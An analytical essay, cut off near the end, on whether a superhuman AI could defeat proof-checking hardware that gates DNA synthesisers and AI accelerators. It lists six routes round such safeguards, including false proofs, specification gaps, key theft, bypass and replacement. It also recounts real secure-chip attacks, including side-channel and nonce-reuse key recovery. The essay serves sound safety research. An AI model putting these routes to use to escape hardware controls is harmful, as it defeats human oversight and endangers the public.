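# Whether a superhuman AI could defeat tamper-resistant proof-checking hardware

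## What proof-checking hardware is and what defeating it would mean

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed safeguard against AI systems that nobody can fully trust. A small secure chip sits between the AI and a dangerous piece of equipment, such as a DNA synthesiser, a military drone or a data centre full of AI processors. The equipment runs only after the chip has checked a mathematical proof, a digital signature or both. This safeguard depends on the chip rather than on people understanding the AI, and attackers with laboratory tools and physical access have broken secure chips many times. It is unclear what that record implies about an AI, which might be far cleverer than those attackers but have no laboratory tools and no way to handle the chip.

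### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, called this kind of device a provable contract. It is secure hardware that checks that an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. The name comes from blockchain smart contracts, which are small programs that make a payment once its conditions are met. A provable contract would control a physical machine, called the gated device, in the same way.

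People write down, in a formal language, what the machine may do. An AI submits an action together with a proof that the action meets those rules. A proof checker, a small program or circuit, goes through the proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the logic. The hardware lets the action through if the proof passes and blocks it otherwise. Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* makes this condition strict, so that the contract executes an action if and only if its proof checks out. The AI may write the proof but not the checker. It may also write software for the machine to run, with a proof of good behaviour attached, an arrangement that the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s as proof-carrying code.

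Tegmark and Omohundro gave two reasons for wanting hardware in this position. The first is that an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who control access to a weapon or a laboratory. The second relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argued that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find that way. This is right for a finite machine that somebody has described completely. Either some series of inputs leads to a forbidden state or a proof exists that none does, though the proof might be hopelessly long. But the argument applies to the description, and whether any description can cover a physical chip well enough is a separate and harder problem.

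### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. In Metamath, a proof language that Norman Megill created, the basic operation is substitution. Suppose an axiom is "P implies (Q implies P)", and a later line is "(A and B) implies (C implies (A and B))", justified by that axiom with "A and B" in place of P and C in place of Q. The checker makes the substitution and compares the result with the line symbol by symbol. It also tests side conditions about which variables must stay distinct. These checks require no judgement, and a proof with one wrong symbol fails.

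That is why the program can be so small. Raph Levien wrote a complete Metamath checker in about 300 lines of Python, the example Tegmark and Omohundro relied on. Omohundro's later essay points to a Python checker of 708 lines, which is still small. The precise definition of the language takes about four pages, according to Metamath's website. Checking is also fast. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) describes a successor system that checks the main Metamath library, more than 23,000 proofs, in under 200 milliseconds. Its checking time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof.

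Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a proof were a string of 100 binary digits, there would be $2^{100}$ candidates, or about $10^{30}$, far too many to try one by one. A good prover shortens the search by guessing useful intermediate results. If it guesses the right halfway point, it can run two separate searches over strings of 50 digits, which involve only $2^{50} + 2^{50}$ candidates, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to supply the skill needed to make such guesses. A person can still read the program that checks the AI's proofs, however strange or long they become.

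### A DNA synthesiser with a sealed chip

Tegmark and Omohundro list DNA synthesisers among the machines to protect, and a benchtop model that builds strands of DNA to order is a convenient test case. An AI designs a strand and sends the machine an order, which must come with two attachments.

One attachment is a digital signature from a biosafety authority that has approved the sequence. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The other attachment is a proof that the machine's instructions, run on a formal model of the machine, build the approved sequence and nothing else. Nobody can yet write a formula that separates harmful DNA from harmless DNA, so the design leaves that judgement to people, whose approval the signature records. The proof covers the part that people can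 formalise.

The safeguard itself has five parts:

- the checker, which tests the proof and the signature;
- the keys, namely the authority's public key, which may be common knowledge as long as nobody alters it, and a private key of the chip's own, which must stay secret;
- the sensors, which might measure temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure;
- the enclosure around all of these;
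- the link from the chip to the pumps and valves that make the DNA.

An enclosure is tamper-resistant if it is hard to open or alter, for instance because the chip is encased in tough resin. It is tamper-evident if opening it leaves a trace, such as a broken seal. That trace helps only if an inspector looks at it, and by then the strand may already exist. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion and reacts to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one way to build this for AI chips, which is to run a fine conducting mesh through the walls and measure its electrical properties continuously. A hole in the wall changes the reading and triggers the response, and a battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power.

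The usual response is to erase the keys, which is called zeroisation. Under the glossary definition from NIST, the American standards institute, no information about the key's value can be recoverable afterwards. On the synthesiser, zeroisation is useful only if the pumps can't run without the key, so a sensible design would have them obey only commands that the chip has authenticated with its private key. Petrie and Aarne pointed out a weakness in a related scheme, in which the key decrypts firmware that the device needs. An attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once, perhaps from a disloyal employee, could use it on every device of the same type. In some settings, Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted the machine to destroy dangerous chemicals or biological material when someone breaks in.

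Two kinds of attack don't require opening the enclosure. Side-channel attacks use information that leaks through physical effects of computing, such as timing, power draw or radio emission. If the synthesiser's chip draws slightly different amounts of current depending on the digits of its private key, someone who records the current may be able to work out the key. Fault injection disturbs the chip so that it makes an error at a chosen moment. A brief dip in the supply voltage, just as the chip compares a signature with the expected value, might make it accept an invalid signature. Designers commonly defend against fault injection by having the chip repeat important steps and check that the results match.

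### The version for AI chips

The most detailed engineering proposal is for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, calls the idea FlexHEG. Each accelerator would share a secure enclosure with an auxiliary chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and can enforce rules on it. A rule might cap the computation that goes into one model, or require a licence for large training runs. Updates to the rules would need signatures from parties that the owners or governments had agreed on, possibly several states.

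The strongest arrangement that Petrie and Aarne considered, which they called an interlock, puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The guarantee processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box. Encryption protects whatever leaves the enclosure, so guarantee processors in different machines can exchange messages that outsiders cannot read or change.

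FlexHEG differs from a provable contract in its purpose. Its designers had rival states in mind and wanted it in large part for verification. The guarantee processor signs a statement, for example that a model used less than some amount of computation, and the other side checks the signature. This doesn't require the device to block anything. Petrie and Aarne thought a tamper-evident enclosure was enough for statements about the past, because cheating on many devices would be discovered. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can remove the rules. They listed several ways to disable it, including a surge from a charged capacitor, tiny one-way electrical connections spread through the chip, and, more experimentally, a reactive material that burns out critical components.

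David Dalrymple originally envisioned FlexHEG as a device with no software bugs that was "impervious to physical tampering". In their later report, Dalrymple, Petrie and colleagues judged it implausible that anyone could justify so much trust in a technology before it had been widely used, and they thought early versions would likely need occasional physical inspections.

### Six ways to defeat the device

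The most direct way to defeat the hardware is to get it to accept a false proof. The AI submits an order that breaks the rules, along with a proof that the chip should reject but doesn't. A programming error in the checker can cause this, or a fault that someone induces while the checker is running.

An AI may not need to break anything, because a harmful order can have a valid proof if the specification misses the harm. Suppose the authority signs any sequence that is absent from its list of known pathogens, and the AI designs something dangerous that no list contains. The checker, keys and enclosure would all work as intended, and the machine would make the strand. Petrie and colleagues gave an example from computing, in which a device can establish that an accelerator is searching software for vulnerabilities, but the computation looks the same whether the user means to repair them or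 exploit them. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that nobody knows how to formalise "don't harm humans" and proposed starting with properties that are easier to state, many of them in computer security.

A third route is to attack the keys. Anyone who holds the biosafety authority's secret key can approve anything, and that key is kept in an office or a data centre, away from the synthesiser. An attacker might steal it, forge signatures by breaking the cryptography, or persuade an official to sign. The chip's private key is less useful because it gives access to only one machine, unless the machines trust one another. In the FlexHEG communication scheme, for example, an attacker who compromised one device could use the keys it held to read or imitate traffic from the devices that send data to it.

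An attacker can also bypass the chip without damaging it. If a synthesiser's pumps respond to electrical signals from any source, someone can wire in a different controller and run the machine without the checker. The interlock is meant to prevent this. For the same reason, Petrie and Aarne preferred a guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator. They expected add-on hardware for existing machines to be easier to separate from what it guards.

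In a replacement attack, the attacker swaps the whole safeguard for a lookalike that approves everything, either in the field or earlier, in the factory or in transit. Using an older synthesiser that never had a chip has the same effect. Petrie and colleagues regarded replacement as a very difficult problem for military equipment, whose owner could exchange the chip once a conflict began. They also expected some actors to stockpile AI processors without guarantee processors.

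In the last kind of defeat, an attacker deliberately sets off the tamper sensors so that the device destroys itself, or at least its keys. A hospital laboratory could lose its synthesiser this way, or a country its data centres, even though no dangerous DNA is made. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that attackers could use self-destruction for denial of service, which is an attack that aims to stop a system from working. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuitry separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. False alarms are also a problem, because an owner who keeps losing expensive machines has a strong reason to ask for less sensitive sensors.

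### What "it cannot prove a falsehood" promises

Tegmark and Omohundro based their case on the claim that an AI, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". The first half is correct if read strictly. Let $S(a)$ be the statement that action $a$ meets the specification. If a correct checker accepts a proof of $S(a)$, then $S(a)$ follows from the axioms. This holds whether the proof came from a mathematician, a superintelligence or a random number generator, so greater intelligence doesn't help the attacker at this step.

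Concluding that the synthesiser is safe requires several more premises. The axioms must be consistent, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. The checker must implement the rules of the logic without error, and the chip must execute the checker as written. The axioms about pumps, reagents and valves must match the real ones, $S$ must rule out the harm that people care about, and the checker's verdict must control the pumps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Omohundro wrote with a larger group, includes one of these limits in its definition by stating that a guarantee holds for a safety specification with respect to a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

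Carneiro worried little about the axioms, since logicians have studied the standard systems closely and widely believe them trustworthy. He worried more about the implementation, which includes the compiler, operating system, firmware and hardware. Levien's 300 lines also depend on a Python interpreter and a processor, which the count leaves out. Carneiro considered proving a checker correct down to its transistors but decided against it, because most chip designs are secret and change too quickly. He stopped at machine instructions and took the processor's behaviour as given. A sealed, single-purpose chip could avoid both obstacles if its design were published and stayed fixed for years.

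He also found a gap in Metamath. It treats a definition as another axiom, so a bad definition can make false statements provable. Only one of the 17 Metamath checkers he counted tested definitions for soundness. An AI that could slip a bad definition into the synthesiser's rule file could use it to prove falsehoods that don't follow from the original axioms. Metamath Zero therefore checks definitions. It also keeps the statements that people must read and trust in a separate file from the proof, which they don't need to read or trust.

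Errors in checkers are a practical concern. In July 2026 a release note from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, reported a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core that makes the final check on proofs. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program running in the same process could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a contradiction, but the flaw did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrustworthy proofs. Six days later Lean patched another kernel flaw that did affect the recommended procedure.

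The later case matters most for proof-checking hardware because it involved a second checker. The independently written checker nanoda did not share Lean's flaw but had contained a different one, and Ramana Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both. Metamath's maintainers argue that several independent checkers give strong protection because they are unlikely all to contain the same bug. This is a good argument about accidental errors, but someone who deliberately designs a proof can defeat two checkers whenever each has an exploitable bug, even if the bugs differ.

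Other failures have come from code around the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a checked proof of the theorem. The bug was in a routine for cutting up text, outside the kernel, and the security firm found it while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. A blog post from April 2026, *who watches the watchers*, reported bugs affecting a formally verified program for handling zip files, one in the Lean runtime beneath it and another in a parser that the proofs did not cover. These cases show that every component the verdict passes through has to be small and verified. They don't imply that the synthesiser's chip would have such bugs, because Lean is a far larger system than a 300-line checker.

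Provable contracts may also accept signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which can compress a long proof into a short certificate that a modest chip can check. As far as anyone knows, forging a signature or most of these certificates is infeasible, though not impossible. The AI's ability matters here because the security rests on an assumption about how hard certain computations are.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

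Whether an AI could manage any of the six defeats depends on what sort of attacker it is, which people who write about superhuman AI often leave unspecified. On the most modest reading, it is a single attacker as skilled as the best human specialists. Tegmark and Omohundro expected every artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to hack systems and break codes at about that level. Such an attacker knows the published methods for extracting a key from a chip and can choose sensibly among them, but it can reach the synthesiser only over a network.

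A stronger attacker consists of thousands of such experts working in parallel at many times human speed. Each of its ideas could have occurred to a human specialist. Its advantage is that it can examine every line of firmware and every published circuit diagram, and its copies can share what they learn, as Omohundro noted of AI tools that hunt for software flaws. Petrie and colleagues wanted the FlexHEG design to be open source so that rival states could audit it, but this would also let every copy of the attacker read it.

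On the most extreme reading, the attacker discovers physical effects or methods that no human knows. People have produced similar surprises. Tegmark and Omohundro cited a backdoor that researchers demonstrated in 2016, in which a capacitor hidden in a chip gains a little charge each time a rare instruction runs, until the charge opens access. A description of the chip purely in ones and zeros would leave out that charge. Someone had to add the capacitor during manufacture, but an attacker that understood physics better than the chip's designers might find effects that were in the hardware from the start. A list of known attacks would be least useful against this attacker, and the synthesiser's sensors cover only the intrusions that its designers thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro asked for proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack.

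## What past attacks on secure chips required

Successful attacks on secure chips have differed in how close the attacker had to get to the chip, what the equipment cost and how much of the work the next attacker would have to repeat. One attack took an ion-beam workstation and months of practice, another used a circuit board costing less than €50, and a third left the device's casing untouched.

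### Opening the chip

Tarnovsky (2010), in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, described an invasive attack on an Infineon chip widely used as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores a computer's encryption keys. In an invasive attack, the attacker opens a chip and reads signals from its internal wiring. Chips like this keep their memory encrypted, but the processor core can only run decrypted instructions, so some internal wires must carry those instructions unencrypted. To get through the protective mesh over these wires, Tarnovsky needed a focused ion beam workstation, which cuts and deposits metal at microscopic scale. He also needed very fine needles to pick up the signals.

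He spent about six months on it, according to Robertson (2010), in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, although Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, put it at nine. IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011) attributes four of the six months to problems that arise with any chip whose features are smaller than 200 nanometres, such as cutting metal layers without causing short circuits, and only about two to this particular chip. Once he had the method, each further chip took six or seven hours, according to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010).

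The cost is less certain. Redmond Magazine put the price of doing the work commercially at about $200,000, while IEEE Spectrum gave the same figure for laboratory equipment alone. But an attacker can rent the most expensive instrument, the microscope. Tarnovsky told Wilson that microscope time cost $350 an hour, so seven hours would come to about $2,450. He said the work was "not incredibly hard" once you know what to do, but he went through many chips and needles while learning, which he could afford because practice chips cost pennies.

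Infineon replied that it had known this type of attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it too demanding to affect many users. One of its vice-presidents told Robertson that an attacker would be "just attacking one computer". The attacker does have to extract the keys from each chip separately, but Tarnovsky expected the method to work on every Infineon chip of the same design, including those in satellite television equipment. IOActive claimed that the techniques also applied to competing manufacturers' chips, though Tarnovsky had not yet tried them on any of those when he gave the talk.

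It is unclear how far this case applies to a tamper-responsive device. Wilson described a mesh that would disable the chip if someone tampered with it, and Tarnovsky complained of software traps triggered by any mistake. But IOActive listed the lack of a penalty for opening the shield among the chip's weaknesses, and traced the design back to about 1998. An enclosure that reliably destroyed its keys when breached would have been a harder target. An inspector would also have a good chance of noticing an invasive attack afterwards, because such attacks leave evidence or even destroy the device (lecture slides, *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips*, 2011).

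### Measuring a chip from outside

An attacker doesn't need the ion beam if the chip leaks its secrets. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted private keys from a YubiKey 5, a small USB device for logging in to websites that also contained an Infineon secure chip. He had to open the plastic case but not the chip's own package, and he recorded the chip's radio emissions with a probe held just above it.

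The attack exploits the way a common type of digital signature, ECDSA, works. The signer has a long-term private key $d$ and picks a fresh secret number $k$, called a nonce, for every message. If $h$ is a short fingerprint of the message and $r$ is a number computed from $k$, then the signature consists of $r$ and

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is a public constant. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows everything here except $k$ and $d$. Whoever learns $k$ for even one signature can therefore rearrange the equation to get the private key:

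$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N.$$

The chip has to invert $k$ to calculate $s$. Infineon's inversion routine took slightly different amounts of time for different numbers, and the emissions revealed those differences. Infineon had disguised $k$ by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, so a computer can search all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values.

Roche estimated that his equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. He also used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000 on the YubiKey, but was confident that his cheaper one would have been enough. After opening the device, an attacker would need it for a few minutes, followed by an hour to a day of computing. A 2021 attack by the same laboratory on Google's Titan security key needed about ten hours with the device.

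Developing the attack took two years, with long breaks. Roche studied the routine in early 2022, stopped, tried a first version of the attack in 2023, gave up that summer, and returned to it in early 2024. He did much of the work on a cheap smart card with a similar Infineon chip, because he could load known keys into the card and compare them with its emissions. The attack worked on that card on 21 March 2024 and on the YubiKey fifteen days later. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) recounts that NCC Group, a security company, accepted a request to reproduce the attack later in 2024.

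The flaw had survived for 14 years and about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing under Common Criteria, the international certification scheme for secure products. The laboratories that carry out these evaluations can read the source code, whereas Roche worked without it. They may have missed the flaw partly because specialists thought the inversion method was safe. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on it and quoted a 2020 paper that described it as safe as far as its authors knew. If the evaluators shared that assumption, their evaluations provide much less assurance than the same number of independent attempts to break the chip would.

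Infineon wrote a patch that lengthens the disguising number, but most affected chips cannot be updated once they are in use. An attacker must still take new measurements to steal each secret, so breaking one YubiKey gives them a method for attacking others but not the keys stored on them.

### Tapping a server's memory

The cheapest physical attacks in recent years were on far more expensive machines. Intel and AMD server processors offer trusted execution environments, or secure enclaves, meant to protect a customer's program even from whoever runs the server. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and can sign an attestation, a statement that it ran the customer's code. Signing attestations is close to what the FlexHEG guarantee processor would do for AI chips.

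In 2025 two groups of researchers defeated these protections with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing less than €50 that actively redirects memory accesses so that two addresses lead to the same place. This lets an attacker read and change protected data. The Leuven researchers had earlier used a related attack called BadRAM, and manufacturers had released new firmware in response. Battering RAM defeated that firmware too, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

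The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. It works because the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted value. Intel explained that the researchers could use this to build a dictionary that translated encrypted values back into plain ones. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built their interposer from second-hand electronics for under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

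The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended the attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory and called the new version TEE.fail. The interposer again cost under $1,000. Schneier (2025) noted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes about three minutes, though the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The server's owner can meet that requirement without much difficulty.

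An attestation key is valuable because it works outside the machine it came from, so one broken machine can damage trust in many others. The WireTap researchers said that a hacker with a stolen key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", Intel's enclave technology, while running the code without SGX's protection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Keys taken with TEE.fail also undermine the equivalent protection on Nvidia's AI processors, according to SecurityWeek, because an attacker can run AI workloads without the protection that the customer expects.

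These attacks were cheap partly because the manufacturers had never promised to stop them. Intel treats interposer attacks as out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Anyone who opens the server can reach the connection between processor and memory on the circuit board. If a FlexHEG-type enclosure covered the memory as well, the attacker would have to get through the enclosure first, and $1,000 would no longer be a fair estimate of the cost. The figures still apply to any proposal that uses ordinary enclaves as they are.

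### Taking keys through the command interface

Unlike the server processors, the IBM 4758 had a tamper-responsive enclosure with a fine mesh and sensors. Banks installed the card in their computers to protect, among other things, the keys used for cash-machine PINs. In 1998 it became the first device to reach level 4, the highest level of the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware.

In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, doctoral students at Cambridge, extracted keys from an IBM cryptographic card without touching its enclosure. They worked through the commands that IBM's banking software offered to authorised users. Each was reasonable by itself, but a certain combination made the card output its strong keys encrypted under a much weaker one, which an attacker could then find by trial and error.

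That search was still long because the weaker key used the old DES cipher, which has $2^{56}$ possible keys, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$. But an attacker who could make the card create $M$ keys needed to find only one of them, so the expected number of trials fell to roughly $2^{56}/M$, or about $4 \times 10^{12}$ with 16,000 keys. Bond and Clayton's search took about two days on a $995 circuit board. Beforehand, an attacker needed about 20 minutes with the card and a permission that a bank would give only to certain staff. IBM changed the software early the following year.

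The sensors had nothing to detect, because the card was carrying out commands from an authorized user. No one appears to have published a successful physical attack on the 4758. This is some evidence that the enclosure was good, but how much depends on how many capable people tried. Experts physically tested the card for its certification. Outside the laboratories, however, far fewer people had a reason to attack a banking card than a games console or a television smart card, and anyone practising would have had to destroy cards that cost much more than Tarnovsky's chips.

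### A console that lasted four years

The PlayStation 3 shows that the number of years a device survives can be a misleading measure of its security. Sony released the console in November 2006, and it would run only software that carried Sony's digital signature. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that it could calculate the private key used to make those signatures.

Sony had used ECDSA, the signature scheme in the YubiKey attack, but without choosing a fresh nonce each time. If two messages with fingerprints $h_1$ and $h_2$ have signatures made with the same $k$, subtracting one signature equation from the other removes the private key and leaves

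$$k = (h_1 - h_2)(s_1 - s_2)^{-1} \bmod N.$$

The private key can then be calculated as before. This step needed no laboratory equipment, although the group had to get past other protections before it could examine the signatures. The signing key had never been inside a console. It was in the same position as the biosafety authority's key in the DNA synthesiser example, and anybody who knew it could sign software that existing consoles would accept.

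The group argued that the console had lasted so long mainly because Sony had let its owners run Linux on it. Skilled hobbyists could already run their own programs, so they had little reason to attack it. Sony left Linux out of a new model in 2009 and removed it from older consoles in April 2010, after the hacker George Hotz had used fault injection to get around one of the console's protections. By the group's account, the console withstood serious effort for about a year. The group had an interest in making the break look quick, but any device that has gone unbroken for a decade may likewise have faced serious attacks for only part of that time.

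### Developing an attack and repeating it

The table gives the main figures. Time per device excludes getting hold of the device, which can be the hardest part.

| Device | Year | Who attacked | Physical access | Equipment and cost | Time to develop | Time per device | Did one success open others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon TPM chip | 2010 | Tarnovsky | Yes, chip opened | Ion-beam workstation and needles; about $200,000 | 6 months (9 in one account) | 6–7 hours | The method did for the same design; keys had to be extracted chip by chip |
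| YubiKey 5 (Infineon chip) | 2024 | Roche | Yes, outer case opened | Probe, oscilloscope and computer; €10,000–40,000 | 2 years, with breaks | Minutes of measurement, then an hour to a day of computing | The method did; each secret needed new measurements |
| Intel and AMD servers (Battering RAM) | 2025 | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Yes, at the memory slot | Interposer under €50 | No figure | No figure | Stolen attestation keys could imitate genuine machines |
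| Intel servers (WireTap) | 2025 | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Yes, at the memory slot | Interposer under $1,000 | No figure | 45 minutes | As above |
| Newer Intel and AMD servers (TEE.fail) | 2025 | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Yes, plus control of the operating system | Interposer under $1,000 | No figure | About 3 minutes | As above, and for Nvidia's AI processors |
| IBM 4758 | 2001 | Bond and Clayton | Enclosure untouched; needed a user's permission | Circuit board, $995 | No figure | 20 minutes, then about 2 days of computing | The method did, on cards with the same software |
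| PlayStation 3 | 2010 | fail0verflow | Yes, to a console they owned | Console and ordinary computers | About a year, by the group's account | Almost none once the key was known | Yes, all existing consoles |

Where both times are known, developing the attack took far longer than repeating it. If Tarnovsky worked full-time for six months, he spent around 1,000 hours on the first chip, about 150 times as long as on a later one. The ratio is even larger for the YubiKey if only the minutes of measurement count as repeating the attack. Smart card certifiers also score finding an attack separately from repeating it when they calculate its "attack potential", which reflects the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs.

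Someone who repeats a known attack saves mostly thought and practice, and still needs nearly the same access and equipment. Repeating Tarnovsky's attack takes months less learning but still requires the ion beam, and someone with Roche's software still needs a few minutes with the victim's YubiKey. The PlayStation attack was different because it produced a key that anyone could copy.

The development figures are also likely to be too low, because they come from successful attacks and most failed attempts go unpublished. They exclude the attackers' earlier experience too. Tarnovsky ran a business analysing secure chips, and Roche's laboratory had already broken the Titan key. A newcomer would have needed much longer than six months or two years.

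### Where strong enclosures fail

The 4758 is the clearest example of a strongly enclosed device that failed at its interface, but there are others. Roche named ROCA and TPM-Fail as probably the most important recent attacks by independent researchers on certified secure chips. ROCA, published in 2017, showed that Infineon chips generated RSA keys with so much hidden structure that an attacker could compute some private keys from the public ones, without access to the chip. TPM-Fail, from 2019, recovered signing keys from TPMs by timing their responses. In one demonstration, the researchers did this over a network to an Intel firmware TPM in about five hours.

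This is only a tendency, since Tarnovsky, Roche and the memory-bus researchers all had to handle the hardware. But interface attacks matter most for an attacker that can't physically handle the chip, and the sensors and mesh of a provable contract would not stop them. A proof-checking chip should at least have a smaller interface to attack. The 4758's banking software offered many commands for creating, combining and exporting keys, and Bond and Clayton's attack depended on how those commands interacted. A chip that accepts only an order, a proof and a signature, and has no command for exporting a key, would leave an attacker far fewer combinations to try. Its designers would have to avoid adding commands later for backups, repairs and key changes, the kinds of functions banks needed from the 4758.

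## Whether the record limits an AI from above or from below

The record of past attacks supports two opposite arguments about what an AI could do. One is that the attackers had hands and laboratories, which an AI lacks, so an AI could do no more than they did. The other is that the attackers were ordinary people, so a superhuman AI could do at least as much.

### The two arguments

The upper-bound argument runs as follows:

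1. Every defeat of a well-defended chip required someone to hold the chip.
2. It also required skilled people and laboratory tools.
3. An AI has neither, and cannot get them without somebody noticing.
4. Nothing that an AI can reach from outside, such as a network connection or the chip's own commands, is enough to defeat the chip.
5. Therefore the chip holds against an AI.

The lower-bound argument starts from the same attacks:

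1. Individuals and small teams have defeated many secure chips, including certified ones.
2. A superhuman attacker can do at least whatever those people did.
3. The chips that guard dangerous machines will resemble the chips that people have broken.
4. Therefore a superhuman AI can defeat those chips too, and the record shows the least to expect of it.

### Testing the inferences

The upper-bound argument is valid, but its conclusion that the chip is secure follows from just two of its premises, that the AI cannot get the hands and tools for a physical attack and that no attack it can make without them is enough to defeat the chip. The history of past attacks matters only as evidence for these two premises, and it is weak evidence that attacks without physical access can't work. Someone who can buy a chip and open it has little reason to look for a harder way in over a network.

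The record also contains exceptions. Bond and Clayton took keys from the IBM card through its commands, and TPM-Fail recovered a signing key over a network. These cases count against the first premise unless those devices were not well defended at the interface. But if "well-defended" excludes every chip that someone has broken from outside, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help predict whether the next chip will be broken. The conclusion is also narrower than it looks, because an attacker who steals the biosafety authority's signing key can get past the safeguard without defeating the chip.

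The weak step in the lower-bound argument is the claim that a superhuman attacker can do whatever people did. Tarnovsky succeeded because he had skill, an ion beam, needles and a supply of cheap chips, and greater intelligence replaces only the skill.

A little notation makes the gap clear. Let $B(s, m)$ mean that an attacker with skill $s$ and means $m$ can defeat a given device, where "means" covers access, tools and helpers. Extra skill never makes an attacker worse off, so

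$$B(\text{human}, \text{laboratory}) \Rightarrow B(\text{AI}, \text{laboratory}).$$

This is the sound part of the lower-bound argument. But the disputed case is $B(\text{AI}, \text{network})$, an AI with only a network connection, and the record doesn't settle it. The AI has no laboratory in which to repeat the attacks that worked for humans there, but it may be skilled enough to succeed over a network where humans failed. It could defeat the device by getting people or machines to do the laboratory work, or by finding a remote attack that people have missed. Evidence on each of these routes has to come from elsewhere.

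Even for an attacker with a laboratory, the lower-bound argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. The fact that people have broken many chips doesn't imply that they could break any given one. To judge that, we would need to know how often serious attempts succeed.

### What the published record leaves out

Nobody knows how often attempts to break chips succeed, because most failed attempts go unpublished. If twenty teams each spent six months on a chip and one of them broke it, readers would probably hear only about that one. So chips look weaker in the literature than they are, which favours the lower-bound argument.

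Other attackers succeed and keep quiet. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) assumed that states might have secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses and their own tools for physical attacks. The European rules for scoring attacks on secure chips, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), note that rival criminal organisations may not share a profitable attack. The rules also distinguish attack procedures that testing laboratories have developed internally from those available to outsiders. A remote attack is especially valuable to a spy or thief who keeps it secret, so I expect the public record to understate remote attacks more than laboratory ones, which would count against the upper-bound argument.

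It is also hard to interpret the record of a device that nobody has broken. Suppose 80 attackers try independently, each with the same chance of success, and all fail. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the chance is below roughly $3/80$, or about 4%. Infineon's signing code had passed about 80 evaluations before Roche broke it. But the evaluators may not have been independent, as the calculation assumes, and each had limited time. ENISA's current guideline is about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. No proof-checking chip is yet in use guarding a DNA synthesiser, so nobody has seriously attacked one, and the absence of successful attacks is no evidence of strength.

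Future designs may also differ from the chips that people have broken. Petrie proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across an AI accelerator, each of which would stop an essential function unless the block had recently received a signed licence. An attacker would have to get past nearly all of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. The main version stores no secret keys, so an attacker could not extract one with the kind of measurement that broke the YubiKey. If a voltage glitch had an independent 90% chance of fooling each block, the chance of fooling 1,000 blocks at once would be $0.9^{1000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-46}$.

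That figure, like the one for the 80 evaluations, assumes independence. If all the blocks share a design error, an attacker who finds it could defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggested combining blocks that rely on different cryptography with some that use none, partly to protect against attackers with "unexpected capabilities". This is a substantive reply to the claim that future chips will resemble past ones, but the design has not yet been built. Advocates of provable contracts similarly argue that the record does not apply to formally verified hardware, but this depends on what anyone can prove about a physical device.

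### Which premises survive a superhuman attacker

The first case is an AI that matches the best human specialists and can reach the synthesiser only over a network. Contrary to the upper-bound argument, it has the skill, but it still has no tools. The claim that nothing it can do would defeat the hardware is most plausible in this case, because the designers of a chip with a small interface could avoid the mistakes behind the known remote attacks. Such an AI could have worked out Roche's analysis, but it would have needed someone else to hold the probe.

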